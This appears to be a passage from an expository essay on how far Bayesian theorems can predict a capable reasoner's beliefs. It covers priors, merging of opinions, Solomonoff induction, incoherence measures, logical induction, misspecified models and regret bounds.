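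Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, reports that epistemologists have many arguments about ordinary evidence but no satisfactory account of how beliefs should change when someone becomes aware of new possibilities. A doctor could reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but would then have to decide how likely that unknown cause is to produce a high temperature.

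The complete-class theorem can still apply to the doctor. An observer who knows about the virus can include it in the list of worlds and check whether the doctor's whole policy, including what the doctor does after hearing the news, is dominated. If the problem is finite and the policy isn't dominated, the policy is optimal under some prior. That prior covers the virus from the start, although the doctor's own beliefs did not, so the theorem doesn't require the doctor to have held it.

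### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a problem in which a driver has to take the second of two identical exits to get home. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. At each exit, the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one.

If the driver has to do the same thing at every exit, the best plan is to drive on, which is worth 1. But on reaching an exit, a driver following this plan may reason that the exit is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving is worth 2 on average. The driver has learned nothing unexpected, yet now wants to abandon the plan. Acting on this reasoning means leaving at the first exit and getting 0.

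The planning derivation doesn't apply here, because the observation "I am at an exit" comes up twice on the same trip, so the driver applies d(x) twice. Conditionalisation doesn't help either. The driver is uncertain about their position on the trip, and seeing an exit rules out no possible world, since they were certain to see one.

The driver can do better by randomising at each exit. A driver who leaves with probability 1/3 at each exit gets home with probability 2/9 and passes both exits with probability 4/9. The average payoff is 4/3, and no other probability gives a higher one. Tossing a coin before the trip to choose between "always leave" and "always drive on" would not help, because neither plan is worth more than 1.

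Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that a decision at one exit doesn't change what the driver does at the other. On the best plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so a driver who is at an exit is at the first with probability 3/5. Leaving is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 2 at the first exit, because the driver will randomise again at the second, and 1 at the second, so its average value is also 1.6. The driver therefore has no reason to depart from the plan. However, the 3/5 comes from the plan, so the driver has to choose a policy before working out what to believe at an exit.

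## How much "Bayesian for some prior" rules out

Step 4 of the argument for Bayesianism promises predictions about how a capable reasoner will infer and act, but the theorems only establish that some prior fits the reasoner, not which one. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row, and three people who all conditionalise tell us how likely heads is on the next toss:

| What the person believed beforehand | Probability of ten heads in a row | Probability of heads next |
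|---|---|---|
| Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 1/11 | 11/12 |
| The coin is certainly fair | 1/1,024 | 1/2 |
| The first 24 tosses will contain exactly 12 heads, in random order | 1/29,716 | 1/7 |

The first person uses the even spread from our earlier bent-coin example. It goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who, according to *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, wanted to know how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if it has risen every day for 5,000 years. Averaging pⁿ over all biases p gives n heads in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1). The probability of another head after ten in a row is therefore 1/12 divided by 1/11, which is 11/12.

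The third person expects reversals. After ten heads, only two of the remaining fourteen tosses can be heads, so this person gives the next toss a 2/14 chance of heads. That would be the right chance of drawing a red card after ten reds from a shuffled pack of 12 red and 12 black cards.

All three people are coherent. Ten heads surprised the first person much less than the other two, but this gives the others no reason to change their minds, because they started out certain that the first person's view was wrong.

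### Every forecaster has a prior

Imagine any rule that looks at the symbols so far and outputs a probability for each possible next symbol. To get a probability for a whole sequence, we multiply the rule's forecasts along the way:

P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂|x₁) × … × p(xₙ|x₁…xₙ₋₁).

This is called the chain rule. The forecasts at each step add up to 1, so the probabilities of all the ways to continue a sequence by one symbol add up to the probability of the sequence. As Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, a standard theorem then extends these probabilities to exactly one probability function over infinite sequences.

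We conditionalise that function on the first n symbols. The probability of the next symbol is then P(x₁…xₙ₊₁)/P(x₁…xₙ), and everything in this fraction cancels except the rule's own forecast for that symbol. Any such rule therefore amounts to conditionalising some prior on the data, at least for histories to which it gave positive probability.

For example, we can reverse Laplace's rule, so that the probability of heads is the number of tails so far plus 1, divided by the number of tosses so far plus 2. After ten heads, this rule gives 1/12. Following it seems to involve no learning from experience, but it is the same as conditionalising on a particular prior. For the first two tosses, that prior gives 1/6 each to two heads and two tails, and 1/3 each to "heads, tails" and "tails, heads". If the first toss is heads, conditionalising gives a second head a probability of (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3,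 as the rule does. The rule would be correct for draws from an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails", if after each draw we put the ball back and added one of the opposite kind.

Even an untrained language model is Bayesian in this sense if it outputs a probability for every possible next word. Knowing that a forecaster has a prior therefore doesn't tell us whether its forecasts are any good. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) similarly argues that the usual standard of rational belief in economics, having a prior over everything that might happen, is too weak because it does not distinguish rational beliefs from irrational ones.

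### What every prior excludes

The chain-rule argument works because the forecaster answers only one kind of question. A reasoner that answers overlapping questions can contradict itself. If it assigns probability 1/2 to heads on the first toss, 1/2 to heads on the second toss given heads on the first, and 2/5 to heads on both, no prior fits all three answers.

Conditionalisation also excludes some patterns of learning, whatever the prior. By the rules of probability,

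P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not-E) × P(H|not-E),

so the prior is an average of the possible posteriors. A doctor who will become more confident of flu if a test is positive, and also more confident if it is negative, is therefore not conditionalising.

To get predictions about the coin, we need to assume something about the prior. The most common assumption is exchangeability, which means that the probability of a sequence depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, not on their order. The reversed rule isn't exchangeable. It gives "heads, heads, tails" a probability of 1/8 and "heads, tails, heads" 1/6. (Some tests of language models look for this kind of sensitivity to order.)

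De Finetti proved that anyone whose beliefs about an infinite series of tosses are exchangeable can be described as having a prior over the coin's unknown bias. For such a person, seeing heads never makes heads less likely on the next toss, because it can only shift belief towards higher biases towards heads. This excludes the third person in the table, whose beliefs are exchangeable for 24 tosses but cannot be extended to an infinite exchangeable series. It does not exclude the second person, who never learns anything about the coin.

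If we also assume that the prior is reasonably spread out, we can predict a lot. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, compares a sceptic who starts with a 1/9 probability of heads and an optimist who starts with 8/9. After n tosses with k heads, the sceptic's forecast is (k + 1)/(n + 9) and the optimist's is (k + 8)/(n + 9). After ten heads in a row, these are about 58% and 95%. After 600 tosses, the forecasts differ by only about one percentage point, and both are close to the observed frequency.

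But exchangeability is an assumption about the subject matter, and it is often wrong. A weather forecaster should care about the order of wet and dry days, because rain tends to follow rain.

### The same choices with different beliefs

The earlier example of a recession, where we couldn't infer someone's probabilities without knowing their utilities, was one case of a general trade-off. Suppose Anna and Ben are each deciding whether to be treated for a condition:

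| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of having the condition | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Harm from declining treatment, with the condition | 10 | 50 |
| Harm from treatment, with the condition | 2 | 10 |
| Harm from treatment, without the condition | 2 | 2 |
| Expected harm from declining | 5 | 8.33 |
| Expected harm from treatment | 2 | 3.33 |

We got Ben's probabilities and harms from Anna's by multiplying every harm in the world with the condition by 5, dividing that world's probability by 5, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The first two changes cancel, so they leave each product of probability and harm the same. Rescaling multiplies every expected harm by the same number, here 5/3, so the ranking of the options can't change.

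More evidence does not make Anna and Ben choose differently either. A test result multiplies both their odds by the same factor, so Anna's odds stay five times as high as Ben's.

We can do this in every world at once. Suppose two priors P and Q give zero to the same worlds. If we multiply the utilities in each other world w by P(w)/Q(w), someone with prior Q and the new utilities will always make the same choices as someone with prior P and the original utilities. So from choices alone, we can learn at most which worlds the prior gives zero.

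Savage's theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's axioms don't imply this assumption, and no choice could reveal whether it is true. The problem goes away if we have another way to learn the utilities. For example, if we knew that Anna and Ben suffered equally from the illness, we could infer that one of the descriptions in the table was wrong.

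Zynda objects that the same preferences can be described with or without probabilistic beliefs. Suppose someone's degree of belief in each proposition is the square of a probability, so that for a fair coin, heads and tails each get 1/4. If they weight utilities by the square roots of their degrees of belief, they make exactly the choices that an expected-utility maximiser with the original probabilities would make.

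*Realism and representations in decision theory* examines when such alternatives describe different psychologies and when they differ only in notation. The squares seem harmless for predicting behaviour, since they rank propositions in the same order and lead to the same choices. The trade-off between priors and utilities is more serious because it can hide a real disagreement. Anna thinks she is as likely as not to have the condition and Ben thinks he probably doesn't have it, but we can't see this difference in their choices.

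### How adding worlds makes more policies admissible

In the two-urn problem, splitting each world by the colour of the ball made all eight rules admissible. This did not require strange worlds, and ordinary doubts can have a similar effect.

Suppose a clinic tests each patient once, with the usual error rates, and treats only those who test negative. The expected harm is 9.2 for a patient with the condition and 1.9 for one without it. Treating only those who test positive reduces these figures to 2.8 and 0.1, so the clinic's policy is dominated. Now suppose the manufacturer may have swapped the "positive" and "negative" labels. If it did, the two policies exchange figures and the clinic's policy is better. The clinic's policy is therefore admissible, and it is optimal for someone who gives the condition a probability of 1/2 and is nearly certain that the labels are swapped.

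If we allow enough environments, no policy is dominated. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for agents that receive rewards between 0 and 1 and could be in any computable environment, roughly any that a computer program could simulate. For a rival to dominate a policy, the two must choose different actions at some point in some history. We can write a program that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse in this environment, so it doesn't dominate the original policy.

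The program needs to store only one history and one action, so these environments can be very simple. We therefore can't exclude "buddy environments", as Leike and Hutter call them, by considering only simple worlds.

This creates a problem for the argument for Bayesianism. If we count every conceivable world, every system satisfies step 2, but step 4 gives us no predictions. Counting only a few worlds makes being undominated informative, but then we have to justify leaving out the others. We can do this in some cases, such as a card game with known rules, where we know which deals are possible and a policy that loses more than another on every deal is worse.

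### When evidence brings priors together

A Bayesian can reply that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known result of this kind. Suppose two people watch the same infinite sequence and conditionalise on it. The result requires the two to agree on which events are possible, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put the condition in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. Each is then certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that their largest disagreement about any future event will shrink to zero.

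The proof follows the ratio of the probabilities that the two people gave to the evidence so far. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio is certain to converge to a positive number. Once it has almost stopped changing, both people must give further evidence about the same probability, so they agree about the future.

Merging can be slow. The sceptic and the optimist satisfy the condition, and their largest disagreement starts at 0.99. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins with biases drawn from the sceptic's prior. The largest disagreement still averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000, although by then the two forecasts for the next toss differed by less than half a percentage point.

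The condition is also easy to violate. Someone certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and someone certain that it lands heads 75% of the time will never agree, however often they toss it. Someone who starts with Laplace's prior and someone certain that the coin is fair will not fully agree either. If the coin is fair, the first person's forecasts for the next toss approach 1/2. But the second person is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will be exactly 1/2, while Laplace's prior is uniform over all frequencies from 0 to 1 and so gives that exact value a probability of zero, which no finite number of tosses can raise.

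Neth cites a stronger negative result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If your prior gives positive probability to something and mine gives it zero, you must think it possible that the same evidence will move us towards maximal disagreement.

Merging also doesn't guarantee being right, since each person is certain only under their own prior. *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures* notes that for any forecaster, some source makes its forecasts inadequate at every step, so we have to restrict the possible sources. *Characterizing predictable classes of processes* (2009) proves that if some forecaster predicts well for every source in a class, then a Bayesian forecaster with a rather simple prior does too.

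### Solomonoff's simplicity prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for every prediction problem. We take a universal machine, which can run any program, and feed it random bits as its program. The prior probability of a sequence x is the chance that the machine's output starts with x:

λ(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over the shortest-possible programs p whose output starts with x.

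("Shortest-possible" means we can't cut bits off the end of p and still get x.) Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so sequences with short programs are more probable. The total can be slightly less than 1 because some programs stop producing output, but we can rescale the numbers to fix this.

This prior gives definite predictions. Suppose a sequence starts with ten zeros, and that a program that prints zeros forever is 30 bits long while one that prints ten zeros and then ones is 50 bits long. If we consider only these two programs, the next digit is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely to be a zero as a one.

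The prior also guarantees success on any sequence that a program can generate. If the program is 100 bits long, the forecaster gives the correct next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, however long the sequence is. This is because every initial part of the sequence has a prior probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. By the chain rule, this probability is at most the product of the forecasts for the symbols that actually came up. If 101 of those forecasts were 1/2 or lower, the product would be at most 2⁻¹⁰¹, which contradicts the lower bound of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

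However, the length of a program depends on the machine. Neth contrasts a "natural" machine with a "gruesome" one. On the gruesome machine, the program that prints ten zeros and then ones is shorter than the program that prints only zeros. If we swap the two lengths in the example, a one becomes a million times as likely as a zero.

Solomonoff's defenders reply that any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so program lengths on the two machines differ by at most a constant c. But *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that the priors' weights can then differ by a factor of up to 4ᶜ, and notes that c may be large. If c is only 100 bits, the limit is about 10⁶⁰. Averaging over machines doesn't help much either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that averaging over all universal machines gives the same class of priors we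 started with.

A better reply is that all these priors satisfy the condition for merging, since each gives some weight to everything the others do. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that for a short sequence we can choose a machine that predicts any continuation we like, but argues that we rarely start with a short sequence. If we put everything we already know in front of the new data, perhaps all of science, the choice of machine should make little difference. This argument seems the most promising way to get predictions about capable reasoners, because they will usually have seen a lot of evidence before we ask them anything.

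No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior, and Neth shows that the merging argument fails for versions that a computer can calculate. Given any computable forecaster, we can generate a sequence by always choosing the symbol that it considers less likely. A computer can generate this sequence, but the forecaster never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. For example, a forecaster certain that a coin is fair always gives 1/2, and the sequence could be all heads. A different computable forecaster may give the same sequence a positive probability, so the two need not merge.

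Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, also doubts that simplicity explains the prior's success. The guarantee for 100-bit programs depends only on the sequence having a prior probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Any other prior that gives every computable source positive weight has a similar guarantee, whether or not it favours simple sources.

### Acting on a bad prior

Evidence corrects a prior only if the reasoner sees it, and an agent's actions affect which evidence it sees. Leike and Hutter show how much this matters for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward using a prior like Solomonoff's.

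For any computable policy, it is possible to construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives most of its weight to a world that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. Suppose this world has 99% of the weight and the original prior has the other 1%. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 0.01 of the maximum possible reward, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. While it does, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so the 99% never changes.

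With a suitably chosen prior, AIXI would follow a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, which is worse than guessing at random. The agent is still perfectly Bayesian, and its prior gives every computable environment some weight. It learns to predict the results of its own actions correctly, but it never learns what would have happened if it had acted differently.

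Leike and Hutter suggest treating the machines behind such priors as unnatural. An obvious test of naturalness is whether a short program can translate between the machine and a standard one, but we would have to choose the standard. Deliberate exploration helps the agent escape a bad prior, though it may have to try actions it considers very likely to be disastrous.

### Predictions from a known prior

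If we independently know a Bayesian reasoner's prior, we can predict their beliefs precisely. For example, if a patient uses the known 1% frequency of the condition as their prior, we can predict that they will assign it a probability of 15% after one positive test and 77% after two, as calculated earlier. But using known frequencies as priors is an additional assumption that doesn't follow from any of the theorems.

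Sometimes we can instead infer the prior from one answer. Suppose a patient is 50% confident of having the condition after one positive test. Since a positive result multiplies the odds by 18, their odds beforehand must have been 1 to 18. We can then predict about 95% confidence after a second positive result, or about 10% after a negative one.

This calculation assumes the patient accepts the error rates and considers the two results independent once we know whether they have the condition. Someone who thinks a second test would repeat any error in the first will stay at 50% after another positive result, and is just as coherent.

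## What "approximately Bayesian" can mean under limited computation

The patients' posteriors are easy to calculate because there are only two hypotheses and one kind of evidence. A reasoner considering 300 yes-or-no questions would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers to list a probability for every combination of answers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Step 3 of the argument for Bayesianism is therefore only that a capable reasoner is approximately Bayesian.

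### Why exact coherence is out of reach

Coherence requires more knowledge of logic than anyone has. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, and logically equivalent sentences must have the same probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. In arithmetic, no computer program can be exactly coherent and also certain of every theorem, however long it spends on each answer.

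Even where the logic is simple, the calculations can take too long. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every network would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Suppose a logical formula has n variables, and a fair coin flip decides whether each one is true. The formula's probability is at least 1/2ⁿ if some assignment makes it true, and zero otherwise. A method that always calculates this probability would therefore also determine whether the formula can be true, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

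Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. We can see this by adding one more coin, C, to the network. Let E be the event that either C lands heads and the formula is true, or C lands tails and 2n further coins all land heads. If the formula can't be true, the probability that C landed heads given E is 0. If it can, that probability is at least 1/(1 + 1/2ⁿ), which is over 0.999 for ten variables. An estimate off by as much as 0.4 would still show whether the formula can be true.

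These results are about the worst case. Inference is fast on many networks, including tree-shaped ones, so a reasoner could stay coherent by using only networks where inference is fast. But its prior would then depend on what it can calculate, and it might have to ignore connections it has good reason to believe in.

### Three meanings of "approximately"

"Approximately Bayesian" could mean that a reasoner's probabilities are nearly coherent, that its answers are close to those of an ideal Bayesian with a stated prior, or that its results are nearly as good as that Bayesian's. Suppose three patients have each had one positive test. Starting from the known 1% frequency, the ideal Bayesian gives each patient about a 15% chance of having the disease, and with the costs given earlier, the best choice is to decline treatment.

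| Belief in having the condition | Belief in not having it | Coherent? | Close to the ideal answer? | Extra expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 86% | Nearly | Yes | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | Exactly | No | 0.46 |
| 1% | 50% | No | No | 0 |

Probability estimates close to the ideal lead to results close to the ideal, at least when the stakes are limited. In this problem, an error of one percentage point can add at most 0.1 units of harm. But good results don't require accurate estimates, since the patient in the last row makes the right choice with very poor ones.

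Training and competition act mainly on results, so they give us reason to expect nearly ideal results. To predict a system's beliefs at step 4 of the argument, we need its answers to be close to those of a Bayesian whose prior we know. Near coherence doesn't guarantee this, since even the exactly coherent patient in the table is far from the ideal answer.

Theoretical work has made some progress on matching a stated standard with limited resources. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025) constructs an efficient counterpart to Solomonoff's method for all sequences that a randomised program can generate efficiently. The construction relies on an assumption about time-bounded computation.

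### Measuring incoherence

A Dutch book shows that someone is incoherent, but the size of the loss depends on how much they bet. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore measure incoherence by the largest possible ratio of the guaranteed loss to the size of the bets.

Suppose someone assigns probability 0.6 to both A and not-A, and pays $0.60 each for two tickets, one that pays $1 if A is true and one that pays $1 if A is false. They spend $1.20 and get back $1, so they are certain to lose $0.20. Dividing this loss by the total stakes of $2 gives a rate of incoherence of 0.1. If we divide by the largest single stake instead, the rate is 0.2.

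To check that no other pair of bets does worse, let the two tickets pay s and t, with s at least as large as t. The guaranteed loss is

0.6 × (s + t) − s = 0.6t − 0.4s.

With s = $1 and t = $0.80, the guaranteed loss is $0.08, or about 0.044 of the total stakes. If s is at least 1.5 times t, no loss is guaranteed. Both rates are highest when s equals t.

The choice between the two rates matters when someone makes several mistakes. If the same person also has a belief of 0.6 in each of B and not-B, a bookmaker can double both the guaranteed loss and the total stakes by selling tickets on those too. The rate measured against total stakes then stays at 0.1 despite the extra mistake, while the rate measured against the largest stake rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

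We could also divide by the most the person could lose on each bet taken separately. Oddly, paying $1.01 for a certain $1 then counts as totally incoherent, with a rate of 1, because the most the person can lose is a cent and they are sure to lose it. Paying $2 for a certain $1 gets the same rate. Dividing by the stake instead gives a rate of 0.01 for the first bet and 1 for the second.

Schervish and colleagues also apply their method to people who don't post prices. One example is a statistician who uses one measurement to test whether a quantity is 0 or 1, and always sets the chance of wrongly rejecting 0 at 5%. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, this test is optimal for someone who gives 0 a prior probability of about 76%. If the standard deviation is 2, that prior is about 67%. The two tests therefore imply different beliefs about the same quantity, much as the maximin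 chooser's decisions did. If we treat the statistician's preferences between tests as bets, we can construct a guaranteed loss of up to about 8% of the most they could lose on the separate bets.

### When becoming more coherent helps

De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, found that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make beliefs more accurate. One is to move in a straight line towards the nearest coherent beliefs. If someone's beliefs in A and not-A are both 0.6, the nearest coherent beliefs are 0.5 in each. Moving halfway, to 0.55 in each, lowers the Brier score from 0.52 to 0.505, whether or not A is true. It also halves the guaranteed betting loss, from 0.1 of the total stakes to 0.05. So a reasoner can benefit from getting closer to coherence without fully reaching it.

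But whether removing incoherence improves accuracy depends on how the credences change. Moving from credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A to 0.05 in A and 0.95 in not-A removes all the incoherence, and if A is true, it worsens the Brier score from 0.52 to 1.805.

When we can't meet all of the ideal conditions, meeting more of them can also make things worse. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, adapts a result from economics, the theory of the second best. In Daoust's example, Anna knows that A and B are independent and that the chance of both is 0.5. Ideally, her beliefs in A and B should multiply to 0.5, and her beliefs in B and not-B should add up to 1. We measure how far she is from the ideal by squaring the two shortfalls and adding them. Anna's cognitive limits, represented by two equations her beliefs must satisfy, prevent her from meeting both conditions.

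| | A | B | Not-B | Distance from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest Anna can get | 0.892 | 0.701 | 0.235 | 0.0198 |
| If B and not-B must add up to 1 | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.212 | 0.0245 |

Requiring Anna to be coherent about B moves her further from the ideal overall, because it makes her beliefs in A and B too strong. The equations for her limits are arbitrary, so we can't use the example to estimate how often this happens. But it does show that we can't assume more coherence is always an improvement.

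Incoherent reasoners also can't always use the usual formula to update their beliefs. If Joachim, whose beliefs about Sarah were incoherent, learns that she is an astrophysicist, the formula would make him 0.6/0.3, or 200%, confident that she is also an activist. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) extend the Dutch book argument for conditionalisation to find a property that updating plans should have even when the starting beliefs are incoherent.

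In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic doubts that degrees of incoherence are a good way to compare reasoners who are still learning. Suppose Carla and Dev spread their beliefs over a coin's chance θ of landing tails, Carla with density 1/(1 − θ) and Dev with density 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). A coherent density integrates to 1. Carla's integral is infinite and Dev's is π, so Dev is closer to coherence.

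They toss the coin and multiply their densities by the likelihood of the result. If the coin lands heads, Carla's density becomes 1 everywhere, which is perfectly coherent, while Dev's total is π/2. If it lands tails, Carla's total is still infinite and Dev's is again π/2. So a single coin toss determines which of them is more coherent, though both respond to it in the same way. The example depends on not rescaling the densities after the toss. Babic does not rescale them because that would erase the incoherence we wanted to compare.

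### Logical induction

If a reasoner can't know all the logical consequences of its beliefs, we can ask it to do as well as possible before it works them out. Garrabrant and colleagues propose logical induction as a standard for this.

"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so if the sentence has a probability of 50% on a given day, anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents that day. A slow process of deduction keeps proving new theorems as trading goes on. A trader is a program that chooses what to buy and sell based on the prices so far.

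To value a trader's holdings before we know which sentences are true, we consider every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its holdings never fall below some fixed loss under any of these assignments, but there is no limit to how much they can gain. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader that runs in polynomial time exploits them. ("Polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number, such as its square or cube.)

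The logical induction criterion is a weaker version of the Dutch book condition. Ordinary coherence rules out every guaranteed loss, including those that would take years of calculation to find. Logical induction rules out only unlimited losses to traders who can compute their bets efficiently.

For example, suppose a program gives one output for each input, and for every input the market puts 60% on "the output is 0" and 60% on "the output is 1". A trader can sell one share of each claim for a total of $1.20 and will owe at most $1. The trader can repeat this for more and more inputs and make unlimited profits without risk. The market therefore has to learn that the two outputs exclude each other, even for inputs on which nobody has run the program.

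Similarly, suppose the market keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15% for large n. If one digit in ten is a 7, a trader that sells these shares makes an average of 5 cents on each. By waiting for earlier digits to be calculated before betting more, the trader can limit its losses while its profits keep growing. So if nobody can efficiently predict late digits of π, the price has to approach 10%.

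Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It simulates more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which all of them together can gain almost nothing that day. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change continuously with the price. If there is only one sentence to price, and the traders want to buy at 0 and sell at 1, then at some price in between they want to do neither. If they still want to buy at 1, the market can sell to them at that price without risk, because a share pays at most $1.

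The beliefs of a logical inductor become fully coherent only in the limit, where every theorem has probability 1 and no sentence is more probable than one it implies. The inductor can learn many patterns long before deduction settles the individual cases, but the results proved about it give no useful bound on how long this takes. We could replace all its prices for the first million days with nonsense and it would still meet the logical induction criterion, since a finite number of mistakes can't give a trader unlimited profits. The algorithm also doesn't choose what to think about next. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

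Logical induction therefore makes it more plausible that a physical reasoner could satisfy some version of the Dutch book condition, but it doesn't let us predict what a particular system will believe next week. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents it as an answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it hasn't proved or disproved.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

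A limited reasoner can consider only some of the ways the world might be, and the truth may not be one of them. Suppose someone is sure that a coin's chance of heads is either 30% or 75%, when in fact the coin is fair. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the evidence favours 30% by a factor of

(0.3 × 0.7)⁵⁰ / (0.75 × 0.25)⁵⁰ = 1.12⁵⁰,

or about 289. More tosses will make this person almost certain of a false hypothesis. They have made no mistake in applying Bayes' rule, and 30% does fit the tosses better than 75%.

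Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true, and they often hope that the posterior will at least settle on the best one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show that it may not. They predicted one quantity from others using a standard form of linear regression, which assumes that the noise has the same spread at every data point. In their data, the spread varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more variables instead of settling on the best one.

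Their repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

new weight of H ∝ P(H) × P(E|H)^η.

With η = 1, this is Bayes' rule. With η = 1/2, a positive test that would multiply a patient's odds of disease by 18 under Bayes' rule multiplies them by only about 4.2, which raises a 1% prior to about 4%. The SafeBayes method of Grünwald and van Ommen estimates η from the data, and the estimate tends to be small when the usual posterior stays spread over models that make different predictions. They called the results on their data "quite encouraging".

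*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites several other repairs that statisticians have since developed. One, called coarsening, conditions on the model producing data close to the observed data, rather than identical to it.

Anyone who uses these methods has stopped conditionalising on their stated model because they don't fully trust it. A Bayesian can reply that they should have included this distrust in the prior. That is correct in principle, but it requires a list of the ways the model could be wrong, which a limited reasoner lacks. By the chain-rule argument, the forecasts of a method like SafeBayes still match those obtained by conditionalising some prior over sequences of data, though nobody wrote that prior down.

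### Minimising regret without a prior

Another approach is to drop the assumption that any hypothesis is true. Suppose we have N forecasters and want to do nearly as well as whichever one turns out to be best. Our regret is our total loss minus the total loss of that forecaster. The exponential weights method gives every forecaster an equal weight at the start, and then makes each one's weight proportional to

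e^(−η × L),

where L is that forecaster's total loss so far. If each round's loss is between 0 and 1, and we follow one forecaster at random according to the weights, a suitable choice of η keeps our expected regret after T rounds below √(T × ln(N)/2). With ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, that is about 34, or 0.034 per round. With 100,000 rounds, it is about 0.0034 per round. This holds for every fixed sequence of losses, even if all the forecasters are bad.

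Under the logarithmic score, this method turns out to be Bayesian. A forecaster's loss in each round is then minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With η = 1, e^(−L) is the product of those probabilities, which is the likelihood of the data according to that forecaster. The weights are therefore the posterior we get from equal priors, and averaging the forecasts by these weights is Bayesian averaging. (A smaller η gives Grünwald and van Ommen's modified posterior.)

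The guarantee holds in this case because the average gives the whole sequence at least 1/N of the probability that the best forecaster gives it, so its total loss is at most ln(N) higher. With ten forecasters, the difference is at most about 2.3, however long the sequence is.

Although the arithmetic is the same, the weights don't have to be beliefs, and we can use the method while being certain that every forecaster is wrong. The guarantee explains why Bayesian averaging often works well with false hypotheses, but it only limits the loss relative to forecasters on the list. In the coin example, the 30% forecaster's total loss after 50 heads and 50 tails is about 78, and averaging the 30% and 75% forecasters gives a loss at most 0.7 higher. That could still be well above the loss of about 69 for someone who always said 50%, who isn't on the list.

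Regret also usually compares losses on the same sequence of events. If our choices affect what happens later, following a different forecaster might have led to a different sequence, so low regret doesn't show that we chose well.

Wald's theorem still implies that any admissible policy of this kind in a finite problem is Bayes with respect to some prior. But the designer can prove that the policy works without using that prior, and knowing that it exists doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

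### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose every second digit in a sequence is 0, and a computer far more powerful than the reasoner generates the others. A reasoner with ordinary hypotheses needs a probability for every digit, and it may not be able to represent the true source. An infra-Bayesian reasoner can use the hypothesis "every second digit is 0" without assigning specific probabilities to the other digits. This hypothesis is the set of all probability functions that make every second digit 0. The reasoner chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result over the set.

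*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies how agents can learn with hypotheses of this kind. In one of its examples, a hypothesis includes a recommended action for each situation. If the agent takes that action, the hypothesis implies that the reward, plus a number for how promising the next situation is, will average at least some minimum. It implies nothing about the other actions. An agent can therefore benefit from a correct recommendation without a correct model of everything else.

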